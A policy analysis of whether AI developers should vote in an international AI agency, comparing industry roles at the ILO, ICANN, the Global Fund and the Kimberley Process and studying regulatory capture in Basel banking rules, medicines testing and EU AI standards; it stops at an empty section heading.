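A developer too important for an agency to exclude might still cooperate if it had a say in the rules. Companies already have a formal place in several international bodies. Employers vote on treaties at the International Labour Organization (ILO). At ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, companies help choose the board while governments mostly advise. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives companies one vote in 20. The diamond industry attends meetings of the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies off the market, but has no vote. Companies' power to block decisions depends at least as much on the voting rule as on the number of seats they hold.

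### Employers at the International Labour Conference

Each ILO member sends four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) requires governments to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. Delegates vote individually, so the employer delegate can vote against the government of the same country. The Conference adopts a convention by two thirds of the votes cast, which then binds only the states that ratify it.

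The ILO has 187 members. If every delegate voted, there would be 748 votes. A convention would need 499 to pass, so 250 votes could block it. Employers have 187 votes, so if they all voted together they would need 63 more. Those could come from about one in six of the 374 government votes, or from 32 governments if both delegates from each voted the same way. Workers have as many votes as employers, so they could block a convention in the same way.

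Opponents can also block a convention by abstaining, because abstentions don't count as votes cast, and a vote is void if the votes cast amount to less than half the number of delegates attending. In 2005 a convention on working conditions in fishing failed this way, according to ICSF's *A lost opportunity* (2005), which is sympathetic to small-scale fishers. The vote was 288 to 8, one short of the quorum of 297. Employers from rich and poor countries abstained, as did the governments of the United States, China, India and Japan, among others. If one of them had voted against the convention, it would have passed. The abstentions only delayed a fishing convention, since the Conference adopted one two years later by 437 votes to 2, according to ITF's *ILO Fisheries vote ‘a victory for embattled crews’*.

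Employers usually have more influence over what a convention requires than over whether it passes. In June 2026 the Conference adopted Convention No. 193, on people who work through digital platforms such as delivery apps, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to the National Law Review. Most employers voted in favour, according to Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, an account from the union side.

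But employers had tried to weaken the text throughout the negotiations. They argued that regulating technology was outside the ILO's mandate and would intrude on companies' operations and intellectual property, according to Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026). A 2025 proposal would have let workers and their representatives see the source code of the algorithms that manage them. Bot Populi reports that American employers were angry enough to urge their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it.

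The final convention does not go that far. States must require platforms to tell workers about their use of automated systems and how far these systems affect working conditions. Workers also get a written explanation if a decision stops their pay or closes their account. Another clause requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and Derechos Digitales fears that companies will use this clause to keep their algorithms secret. The duties still fall on states, even though employers voted on them. If AI developers had similar votes, they might well accept a duty to report that they had tested a model but resist any duty to show how they had trained it.

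### The dispute over the right to strike

Employers have been much more successful at blocking supervision of an existing convention. Convention No. 87, from 1948, protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. The ILO's Committee of Experts, whose members serve as individuals and review how states apply conventions, gradually concluded that the convention also protects the right to strike. Employers' representatives have disputed this since 1989.

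Each year another committee, made up of governments, employers and workers, picks some of the cases the experts have raised and discusses them with the governments concerned. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases that involved the right to strike. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the employers and workers then could not agree on a list, and the committee discussed no cases of non-compliance on any subject that year. It has met normally since then but has left the right to strike out of its conclusions. The employers achieved this without having to win a vote, because the committee relied on the two groups to agree on its list.

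The workers wanted the International Court of Justice to settle the question. *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) reports that there was no clear majority for this in 2015. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body, which has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, voted 33 to 21, with two abstentions, to ask the Court (ILO, 2023). If all the workers voted in favour and all the employers voted against, governments split 19 to 7 in favour. The employers' organisation, IOE, accepted that a right to strike exists but wanted the ILO's members to negotiate its scope and limits (*Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*).

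On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It did not define the right's scope or conditions (Mishra 2026, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*), so employers can still argue about those. The opinion is only advisory, but courts and governments will find it hard to ignore. According to Third World Network, the Governing Body was due to consider it in November.

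The employers lost the legal argument, but by then they had kept strikes out of the committee's conclusions for 14 years. An AI agency could have the same problem if developers had to agree on which incidents it examined. It would be safer to let the agency's staff choose, as the chemical weapons inspectorate's staff choose which plants to visit.

### Domain companies and governments at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private nonprofit in California, reverses the usual arrangement. Its *At-Large Board Member Candidate Requirements* quotes a bylaw that bars officials of national governments from serving as directors. According to ICANN, a nominating committee selects eight of the 16 voting directors. The bodies for internet addresses, country-code domains such as .uk, and generic domains such as .com choose two each, internet users choose one, and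 the chief executive has the last seat. Directors must act in ICANN's interest, whoever selected them.

Governments sit on an ICANN advisory committee. The board can depart from their ordinary advice if it gives reasons, but it can reject their consensus advice only by a 60 per cent vote, which means ten of the 16 directors. ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) proposed this rule, and Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws* confirms that it entered the bylaws. Advice counts as consensus advice only if no government formally objects, so a single government can deprive the others' advice of its extra weight.

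In 2012, for example, the retailer Amazon applied to run the domain .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region they share. The United States at first prevented consensus against the application, but stood aside in July 2013. The committee then advised ICANN to reject it, and the board did so in 2014. Amazon took the case to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board should have judged the merits for itself, and the company eventually got its domain. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that governments' advice can influence the board well before any vote to reject it. The board can still reject such advice, as it did in 2011 when it approved .xxx, a domain for pornography.

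ICANN binds companies by contract. The registry that runs a domain such as .com, and the registrars that sell names in it, agree to follow ICANN's policies, including some that ICANN adopts after they sign. In September 2003 VeriSign, the registry for .com, began sending people who mistyped an address to its own search page. ICANN threatened to enforce the contract, and VeriSign suspended the service within three weeks.

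These companies also vote on the policies that bind them. ICANN (2009) set out a council for generic domains with three seats for registries, three for registrars, six for commercial users, six for non-commercial users and three for people chosen by the nominating committee, one of them non-voting. The council votes in two houses, and most motions need a majority in both. Registries and registrars together have six of the seven votes in one house, so they can block most policies without allies. A registry that votes against a policy still has to obey it if it passes.

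### Two blocs at the Global Fund

The Global Fund, founded in 2002, raises money mainly from governments and spends it on treating and preventing AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries. Its board has 20 voting seats, divided equally between donors and implementers. Of the ten donor seats, eight belong to governments, one to private foundations and one to companies. Of the ten implementer seats, seven belong to governments of developing countries, one to charities from those countries, one to charities from richer countries, and one to people living with the three diseases.

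The board tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, a motion needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each bloc. When all ten members of each bloc attend, that means seven votes in each, so any four members of the same bloc can block a decision. To do so, the companies' representative would need three allies among the foundations and donor governments, while the three non-governmental members of the other bloc would need only one government to join them.

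The double majority stops donors from outvoting the countries that depend on their money, but it also makes deadlock more likely. In November 2006 the board tried to choose a new executive director, but no candidate got enough support in both blocs. It restarted the search and appointed Michel Kazatchkine the following February. The fund could continue under its existing director in the meantime. A three-month delay would be much more serious if an AI agency were deciding whether a developer could continue a dangerous training run.

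### Observers in the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process began in 2003 as an agreement among governments to certify that rough diamonds do not finance rebel movements. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, and a coalition of civil society groups take part as observers. They sit in working groups and join visits to check how a country applies the rules, but the governments make the decisions by consensus.

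In 2008 Zimbabwe's army killed more than 200 people while taking over the Marange diamond fields, according to human rights groups. The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as those that fund rebels, so its definition didn't cover violence by a government's own soldiers. The participants stopped exports from Marange for a time, but in November 2011 they agreed to let several mines there resume exporting.

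Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped expose the trade in conflict diamonds and start the Kimberley Process, left in December 2011, saying that participants had failed to deal with Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Ivory Coast. Its departure did not stop the exports, and other civil society groups stayed. But the certificate is useful only if buyers trust it, and they had less reason to after one of its earliest supporters left. Leaving publicly may be the strongest protest available to an observer without a vote.

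The industry has no more formal power than the campaigners, but it may need less. Under a consensus rule, a company that dislikes a proposal has to persuade only one government to object, whereas employers at the ILO would have to persuade 32.

| Body | Companies' place | Voting rule | What companies need to block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | One employer delegate per country, a quarter of all votes | Two thirds of votes cast, for a convention | 63 government votes, if every delegate votes |
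| ICANN | Six of seven votes in one house of the domain-name council | A majority in both houses, for most motions | No allies, if registries and registrars vote together |
| Global Fund | One seat of 20 | Two thirds of each bloc | Three allies in the donor bloc |
| Kimberley Process | Observer | Consensus of governments | One government |

### Who would sit opposite the developers

At the ILO, employers and workers have opposing interests and large organisations that can choose delegates. They also need each other, because a factory cannot run without its workers. An AI agency would have no obvious equivalent of the workers. Someone harmed by an AI model may live in another country, may never have used the model, and has nothing to withhold from the developer.

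The developers' own employees could represent the public. Many signed the July statement on a slowdown, and they know more about the risks than almost anyone outside the companies. But they depend on the companies for their salaries, and many own shares. Trade unions are independent and have millions of members, though their main concern would probably be jobs rather than dangerous models. Customers can't easily represent the public either, because many want the most capable model as soon as possible.

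The Global Fund's seat for people who live with the diseases it fights may be a better guide. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be those who run the systems that AI agents attack, such as hospitals, power companies and the volunteers who maintain public software. They have practical knowledge and a clear interest in safety. They could share the seats with unions and consumer groups, but none of these could claim to speak for everyone a frontier model might harm, so governments would still have to do that.

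Huang's proposed council of developers, affected communities and states avoids part of the problem because it would only advise. If the wrong group represented the affected communities, the council's advice would be worse, but nobody would gain a veto.

### How a handful of companies would choose delegates

Suppose the 20 countries whose leaders launched the Call for Control set up an agency on the ILO's pattern, with a developer in place of each employer. There would be 80 votes, and 27 could block a rule. To block one, the 20 developer delegates would need seven government votes, which would take the support of four governments. But very few of these countries have a frontier developer. The delegates from Kenya and Latvia would probably come from companies that buy models from the leading labs, and might prefer stricter rules for their suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI would have no delegate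 unless the United States joined, and then they would share one with Google and Meta.

It would make more sense for developers worldwide to elect a few representatives, but votes would be hard to allocate. If each company had one vote, hundreds of small developers could outvote the five or six that build the most dangerous models. If votes depended on compute, the largest companies would choose all the representatives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could propose names, but all its founders are American. A representative from one developer might also need to see a rival's confidential test results before voting on a rule, and the rival would be right to object.

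Chinese developers might be left out, as they were from the Paris declaration, unless the agency reserved a seat for them. China's government would probably want to approve its companies' candidate. This has a precedent at the ILO, where governments formally nominate employer delegates, but other members might doubt that the Chinese delegate was free to disagree with Beijing.

Developers that publish their models' weights need separate representation because some rules affect them very differently. DeepSeek, for example, cannot monitor people who have downloaded its weights the way OpenAI can monitor its customers. If companies with closed models held all the seats, they might support a monitoring rule that they could easily follow but that made open release illegal. Such a rule might sometimes be justified, but open-weight developers' competitors should not decide that. One seat each for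 a closed American developer, a Chinese developer and an open-weight developer would be a reasonable start. DeepSeek could qualify for the last two, so the agency should not let one company or national group fill both.

The number of seats given to developers would matter a great deal if the agency copied the Global Fund's blocs. Suppose governments formed one bloc of ten, and developers, researchers and affected groups formed a second bloc of ten. Four developers could then block any rule by themselves, while three would need at least one ally.

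### A proposal for four kinds of members

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* is the most detailed recent proposal to bring companies into an international AI agency. The European Union would start the organisation, and states, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. It would deal only with catastrophic risks, leaving out privacy, bias and competition, to keep countries with very different politics together. Two smaller groups, one for rapid response and one of scientists, could meet within hours in a crisis.

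Bayer would give states a veto over the founding standards but not over technical enforcement. Companies would help regulate access to models, but they could not decide alone what counts as a risk. To prevent capture, she proposes rotating seats, public comment periods, rights of appeal and a published account of how the organisation makes its decisions.

Equal representation would still leave companies quite powerful. If each of the four groups had a quarter of the votes and rules needed two thirds, the companies could block a rule with just over a third of the researchers' votes. Many AI researchers work for developers or receive money from them, so the agency would need strict conflict-of-interest rules. It is unclear whether each state could veto the founding standards or only the states as a group. If each state could, the United States or China alone could block all of them.

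Bayer borrows from ICANN for enforcement. Most people and businesses reach powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The organisation would license these APIs and could remove a developer from its register or withdraw access keys. ICANN could create a domain, .aiapi, for licensed APIs.

The threat of losing a .aiapi address would give an agency much less power over AI developers than ICANN has over domain companies. A registry needs an entry in ICANN's central directory because almost every computer relies on that directory to find websites. An AI developer that lost its .aiapi address could offer the same model from a .com address the same day. The penalty would work only if governments or large customers refused to use unlicensed interfaces. Bayer acknowledges that companies could bypass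 the system through unregistered interfaces or closed deployments. Like market controls, the system also would not cover downloaded weights or models that developers use only internally.

### Whether expertise and compliance are worth a vote

Developers know things about frontier models that governments don't, and an agency that never consulted them would write bad rules. This is a good reason to let them attend meetings, comment on drafts and sit in working groups, but a poor reason to let them vote. The diamond industry, for example, contributes its knowledge to the Kimberley Process as an observer. An agency could also require developers to hand over test results whether or not they had a seat, which would matter if one of them left.

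A stronger argument for votes is that companies may be more willing to obey rules they have helped to make. This is probably partly true. Employers might have resisted Convention No. 193 much more if their representatives had not changed it first. But an employer's vote does not make that employer's government ratify a convention. The fishing convention passed in 2007 with only two votes against, but did not come into force until November 2017. American platforms will have no duties under Convention No. 193 at home unless the United States ratifies it, which looks unlikely after its government voted against it. At ICANN, domain companies obey mainly because they have signed contracts and need their entries in the directory.

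An AI agency could offer seats only to developers that signed a contract to admit inspectors, follow the agency's standards and lose their seats if they broke those standards. Losing a seat would not hurt a rich developer much, so the contract could not replace penalties under national law. It would at least prevent a company from voting on rules it had no intention of following.

How much a developer vote would damage the agency's legitimacy depends on what developers voted on. Few people would object to developers voting on the file format for incident reports. Letting them vote on how dangerous a model can be and still be released would be much harder to defend, because the companies would profit from a lenient limit and people in other countries would bear much of the risk. The agency could let developers vote in technical committees on testing methods, and let governments overrule those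 committees by a simple majority. It could also borrow ICANN's duty to give reasons, so that governments would have to explain in writing why they rejected advice from developers or affected groups.

Keeping developers as observers would not limit their power enough if governments decided by consensus. The United States and China might well each demand consensus as a condition of joining. American developers could then block a rule by persuading the US government alone. Even without a vote, they would have more power than employers have at the ILO, where employers do vote.

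## How dominant firms have shaped international rules in banking and medicines

Companies can shape international rules without a vote or a seat. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes capital rules for the world's banks, admits only central banks and supervisors, but large banks persuaded it to let them calculate much of their own required capital. Drug companies helped found the body that writes the international rules for testing medicines. Critics describe both as cases of capture, in which a regulator or standard setter comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

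### What would count as capture

Firms can influence a rule without capturing the regulator. They know their own business, and a regulator that corrects a draft after a firm points out a mistake is doing its job. To show capture, a critic needs evidence that the rule moved towards what the firms had asked for and that this harmed the public. The critic also has to rule out other explanations, such as new evidence that would have changed a neutral regulator's mind.

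Undue influence is hard to prove because regulators may sincerely agree with the firms, either because the firms are right or because the regulators have heard from hardly anyone else. *The Political Economy of Basle II* calls the second possibility "a capture of minds". It suggests comparing what the rules regulate with where the market actually fails, and suspecting undue influence where the two don't match. For example, if the worst AI risks came from models that developers use internally, but an agency's rules covered only models on sale, the gap would deserve an explanation, though it might be an honest oversight.

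### How banks came to estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks prefer to hold less of it because borrowing is cheaper. The first Basel accord, in 1988, required capital worth 8 per cent of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Corporate loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so a $100 million loan needed $8 million of capital whether the borrower was a solid multinational or close to bankruptcy. This gave banks a reason to make riskier loans that paid more interest.

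The committee announced a review in 1998 and published its new accord, Basel II, in 2004. Basel II let large banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year and the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default. A formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement.

Suppose a bank lends a company $100 million for two and a half years and expects to lose 45 per cent of it in a default. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1 per cent, the formula gives about $7.4 million of capital. At 0.5 per cent it gives about $5.6 million, and at 0.1 per cent about $2.4 million. (These figures leave out a 6 per cent increase that the committee added for all such loans.) Halving the estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent cuts the bank's capital by a quarter, so the capital that supported $100 million of loans can support about $133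 million, even though the borrower is just as likely to default. Supervisors have to approve the model, but they need considerable skill to recognise an optimistic one.

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, traces this change to the Institute of International Finance, a Washington lobby for large American and European banks. A former chairman of the Basel Committee had helped found it, and its managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the committee for most of the negotiations. The institute began asking for internal models in November 1997, before the review started.

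Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England found "significant hurdles" to using the models, and two Federal Reserve economists found American banks' systems less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, discussed the idea in only a few paragraphs. The institute then lobbied the committee privately and published a report on how robust the models were. By mid-2000 every member of the committee had accepted the idea, and the second draft, in 2001, set out the approach in detail.

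Small banks noticed only then, and an executive of an American community banks' association told Lall that the modelling approach was "already set in stone" by the time they got involved. India's central bank complained that banks in developing countries would need significantly more capital. When five large developing countries raised similar objections at a private meeting in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The committee made only minor changes to the credit risk rules between the second draft and the final accord.

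Lall thinks timing matters so much because regulators and firms invest in an early decision, which makes it hard to reverse. He expects the effect only where negotiators do not have to defend the result before a well-informed legislature. Legislatures usually had to endorse the committee's agreements, but the rules were too technical for most of them to examine properly.

The evidence that the rules changed is strong, and the evidence of harm is also good because it comes from official estimates. The committee had promised at least to maintain the overall level of capital. One official study found that minimum requirements would fall by an average of 15.5 per cent for banks using the advanced models. Another, in 2006, found that they would fall by up to 26.7 per cent for such banks but rise by 1.7 per cent for banks on the standard approach. Basel II can't have caused much of the 2008 financial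 crisis, since it had barely come into force. But it required very little capital against highly rated bundles of loans, which Lall identifies as the assets that lost the most.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the 1988 weights were crude and a neutral regulator might well have wanted something more sensitive to risk. That could justify a modelling approach with the formula set to keep total capital unchanged, but it does not explain why the committee accepted such large reductions in capital. One former member admitted to Lall that the committee had gone "too far" in relaxing the rules for banks' trading, after the industry convinced it that instruments such as credit derivatives were safer than they turned out to be.

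### How often the banks lost

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied the same accord through archives and interviews and reached a different conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the committee but often failed to influence it, and when they did, the rules sometimes became stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He found several important successes, but they depended on a fragile combination of conditions. Disagreement among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded.

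These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lall set out to explain why Basel II failed to meet its aims, so he concentrated on provisions that large banks had won. Young also examined campaigns that failed. A lobby could lose most of its campaigns and still win the one that determines how much capital its members need. Young's evidence still makes it hard to accept Lall's broader claim that large banks systematically manipulated the accord. It is more defensible to say that they captured some provisions, above all those on internal models, than that they captured the whole committee.

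Small banks objected to internal models but made little difference because, by Lall's timeline, they arrived about three years after the large banks. This is why the case might seem not to fit Young's point about business conflict. Few others were there to object. According to the Green European Journal's *The Wrong Phoenix Rising*, private financial firms and their associations sent about 70 per cent of the 443 comment letters in two rounds of consultation on Basel II, while civil society groups sent only a handful.

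### Basel III

After the 2008 crisis, voters and heads of government began to care about bank capital, and the committee wrote a stricter accord, Basel III. Lall writes in *Ensuring Equitable Reform in Global Financial Governance* that the committee progressively weakened its proposals between 2009 and 2011, mainly to the benefit of large international banks. Commain (2022) points out that the accord still contained demanding new tools that the industry had strongly opposed. The crisis therefore seems to have reduced the banks' influence without ending it.

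The best evidence of how that influence works is in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022), which uses the leaked private positions of American, British, French, German and Japanese regulators on Basel II and III. Regulators were 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if their country's national champions, the big banks whose success the government treats as a national interest, opposed it. The effect was larger when a proposal would hurt those banks but not their foreign rivals. Small banks' views had no effect, even where small banks together had more of the market.

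Haselmann and colleagues doubt that the regulators were only protecting their countries' financial stability, because regulators supported their biggest banks just as much where those banks mattered less to the economy. Support was also strongest among regulators who had worked for large banks. Still, the study cannot fully separate concern for stability from a wish to help the banks. Whatever the regulators' motives, the committee, which decides unanimously, weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals in the sample.

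One dispute concerned an "output floor", a limit on how far banks can use their own models to reduce their capital. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, a senior supervisor at Germany's central bank, called such a floor "a reasonable approach". In November 2016 he said that avoiding one was among Germany's two essential aims. The committee still agreed on a floor in December 2017. Once fully in force, it will prevent banks from using their models to reduce their total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard approach. If the bank in the example had only the one loan, with a standard weight of 100 per cent, it would need at least $5.8 million of capital however low its estimate was.

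Governments have been slow to put this final part of Basel III into law. The European Union has applied most of it since January 2025 but has postponed the rules on trading until 2027. Britain also chose to start in 2027. American regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent. After banks campaigned fiercely against it, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision suggested an increase of about 9 per cent for the very largest banks in September 2024. At the end of 2025 the United States still had no final rule. Housing groups had also objected to the 2023 version, so bank lobbying may not be the whole explanation. But the delay complicates Lall's argument, because deciding again at the national level can correct a captured agreement but can also give firms another chance to weaken a strict one.

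### Medicines regulators and companies at one table

Drug regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded the International Conference on Harmonisation in April 1990 to agree on common requirements for testing new medicines. Now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), it had 23 members and 41 observers by May 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025). The ICH cannot punish companies, but regulators apply its guidelines at home, and companies follow them to get their drugs approved.

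ICH (2021) describes five steps in writing a guideline:

1. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a technical document.
2. All members, including the industry associations, seek consensus on it, and the regulators adopt it as a draft.
3. Regulators consult the public in their own countries, and the experts discuss the comments.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect.

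A regulator has little room to change a guideline after signing off on it. Under *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then make only minor editorial changes, because anything more significant needs fresh approval from all the parties.

### Shorter cancer tests

John Abraham and Tim Reed studied the council's early work on toxicity testing. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, they argue that regulators and companies used talk of innovation to justify "the lowering and loosening" of standards. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), they conclude that the council was speeding up drug development by compromising safety standards in cancer testing.

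A later study, Abraham and Ballinger's *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (2012), explains how cancer testing for new drugs changed. For decades, companies had tested them for up to two years on both rats and mice, because some cancers take most of an animal's life to appear. The industry and European regulators wanted to drop the long mouse study. The FDA refused to rely on a single species, but as a compromise it agreed in 1997 to let companies replace the long mouse study with a six-month test on mice genetically engineered to develop cancer faster. Nobody had yet shown that the short tests could reliably detect substances that cause cancer in people.

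Companies then paid for the validation and controlled it. About 30 firms, mostly drug companies, provided the core funding for a $35 million programme, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. It tested 21 substances, of which only six were known to cause cancer in people. This was a good way to find out whether the tests would raise false alarms about harmless drugs, which companies feared most, but a poor way to find out whether they would miss dangerous ones.

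The tests correctly identified the six human carcinogens in 17 of 32 attempts, missed them in nine and gave unclear results in six. A British expert committee concluded that none of the new tests was a suitable replacement for the long mouse study, but American and European regulators continued to accept them. By the mid-2000s, the most widely used version had given a negative result for 16 of the 17 drugs in applications to the FDA. Most of those 16 had caused tumours in long rat studies. Regulators began to ask for larger tests, with 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15.

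Abraham and Ballinger reject the description of these events by regulators and companies as a process of learning together, because regulators knew about the problems early and acted late. Their evidence is strongest on validation, where the companies' choice of substances served a commercial worry much better than it served public health. It is weaker on harm, since they suggest that dangerous drugs may have reached patients but don't show that any did. They also find that the FDA resisted the industry more than European regulators did, so "partly captured" would be fairer than "captured".

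The council's defenders argue that common rules prevent companies from repeating trials and animal tests for each country, which saves money and brings medicines to patients sooner. This is a good argument for much of the council's work, such as the common format companies can use to apply for approval in several regions, which has no obvious downside for patients. But the argument does not justify the change to cancer testing, because North America, Western Europe and Japan had shared the same standards since the late 1970s.

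Cutting back animal tests can also be scientifically sound. According to Citeline's *ICH Finalizes Guide To Cutting Down On Rat Carcinogenicity Studies*, companies can now skip even the two-year rat study in some cases if other evidence is good enough. This time the council first checked whether other evidence could predict the rat results, and Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024) report the regulators' own assessment in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*. The industry got more of what it had wanted in the 1990s, but the better evidence makes capture a less convincing explanation.

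### What the 2015 reform changed

The council's regulators gave themselves the final say on guidelines in 2012. Three years later they turned the conference into an association under Swiss law. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016) lists the aims, including separating the regulators' decisions more clearly from the industry's role, publishing more about current work, admitting more countries, and relying less on industry money. Industry associations can vote on some matters but not on the adoption of final guidelines.

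The reform does more to limit industry's formal power than the influence it gains from expertise. Industry scientists still help write the first text, and the council still seeks the associations' agreement before regulators adopt a draft. If regulators lack the staff to challenge a technical claim at that stage, their exclusive final vote, which the Basel Committee's regulators also had, may not help them much.

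### Industry influence on AI standards

AI companies have already had a chance to influence the rules for their own models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Drafting began in September 2024, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025.

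Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the EU's AI Code of Practice. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its conclusions need some caution, but it quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complain in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting, after nearly 1,000 participants had worked through the normal process.

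The second draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made this optional, as companies wanted. A reasonable alternative explanation is that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model, and other parts of the AI Act regulate many such uses. Meta also refused to sign the finished code, so it evidently did not get everything it wanted. The evidence shows unequal access and some movement towards the companies' position, but it does not prove regulatory capture.

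The EU's technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are harder to judge. In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act, so whoever writes them has a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice.

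Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) examined the joint committee responsible. Of its 143 members, 55 per cent represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24), according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Almost a quarter of these came from American companies. The campaigners also objected that the process had no public minutes or list of participants. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission replied that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct participants must follow. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

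A majority of seats is evidence that companies had access, but not of how they used it. To test for capture, an outsider would have to compare successive drafts with the companies' requests, and confidentiality makes this very difficult. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a participating country with a stake in the matter can comment on the draft during a public enquiry. Small banks could likewise comment on Basel II. But the AI committee planned strict time limits for dealing with comments, and by that stage its members will have made most of the technical choices.

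### Scarce expertise, early access and few counterweights

Regulators in banking and medicines depended on firms for technical knowledge. The banks built the models and had the data to test them, and drug companies paid for the laboratories that validated the new cancer tests. An AI agency would be at least as dependent. Few people outside the leading developers have trained a frontier model, and even METR needs the developers' permission to examine unreleased models.

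Large banks also got involved about three years before small ones, and drug companies were present from the council's first day. The European code suggests that late access can matter too, if officials are still willing to change the text and most other participants have stopped taking part. An AI agency's first technical drafts might set the definition of a frontier model, the list of risks and the testing methods for years, so developers would have a strong reason to help write them.

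Opposition to the firms was weak because the public's stake, though large, was spread thinly across many people. Almost everyone loses a little if banks hold too little capital, and patients usually can't tell which test a company skipped. Technical language made the problem worse. The AI code attracted far more outside participants than Basel II did, which is encouraging, but most of them had less time and money than Google.

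Competition between developers might provide some of the missing opposition, as Young's work on banks would suggest. Open-weight and closed developers, for example, have different interests in monitoring rules. But rivals are much less likely to expose one another when they want the same thing, and nearly all developers would like to keep inspectors away from their training methods.

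## Rules that could keep an AI agency independent of developers

An AI agency would need developers' models, staff and compute, and companies can delay what they supply or attach conditions to it. Only the developer can give testers an unreleased model, so a tester whose team fears losing early access may write a gentler report, even if nobody offers a bribe. Karpf warns that testers may also want jobs at the company they inspect. The agency would probably have to rent its compute from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Google is a frontier developer, and all three have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI.

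### Keeping companies out of the room

Governments have set stricter limits on the tobacco industry's influence over policy than on any other industry's. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, preferably in public, and to refuse partnerships with them.

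The rule gives officials a good reason to refuse a meeting, but companies have found ways around it. In 2017 Reuters published internal documents from Philip Morris International that described a campaign to influence the convention's conferences, partly by getting governments to send more delegates from ministries other than health. China's delegation has included officials from its state tobacco monopoly.

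An AI agency could not copy Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco treaty in full, because it would need developers' cooperation and most of its members would want AI companies to prosper. Health officials can regulate cigarettes without a tobacco company's help, and they want the industry to shrink. The AI agency could still keep developers out of particular decisions, such as where to set a threshold or which lab to inspect, and take their evidence in writing. It would lose some expertise, because engineers often explain a problem better in conversation than in a written submission.

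The World Health Organization (WHO) has a milder rule for other outsiders. Under a framework its members adopted in 2016, staff check an organisation's ownership, funding and interests before they accept its money, advice or help. WHO refuses to work with tobacco and arms companies and does not borrow staff from any company. It publishes a register of the organisations it deals with. A 2019 WHO evaluation found that offices applied the framework unevenly and that many staff thought the checks were slow. The director-general can relax the procedure in a health emergency. An AI agency would need a similar exception during a serious incident, although that is when it would depend most on the developer.

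### Interests, jobs and meetings

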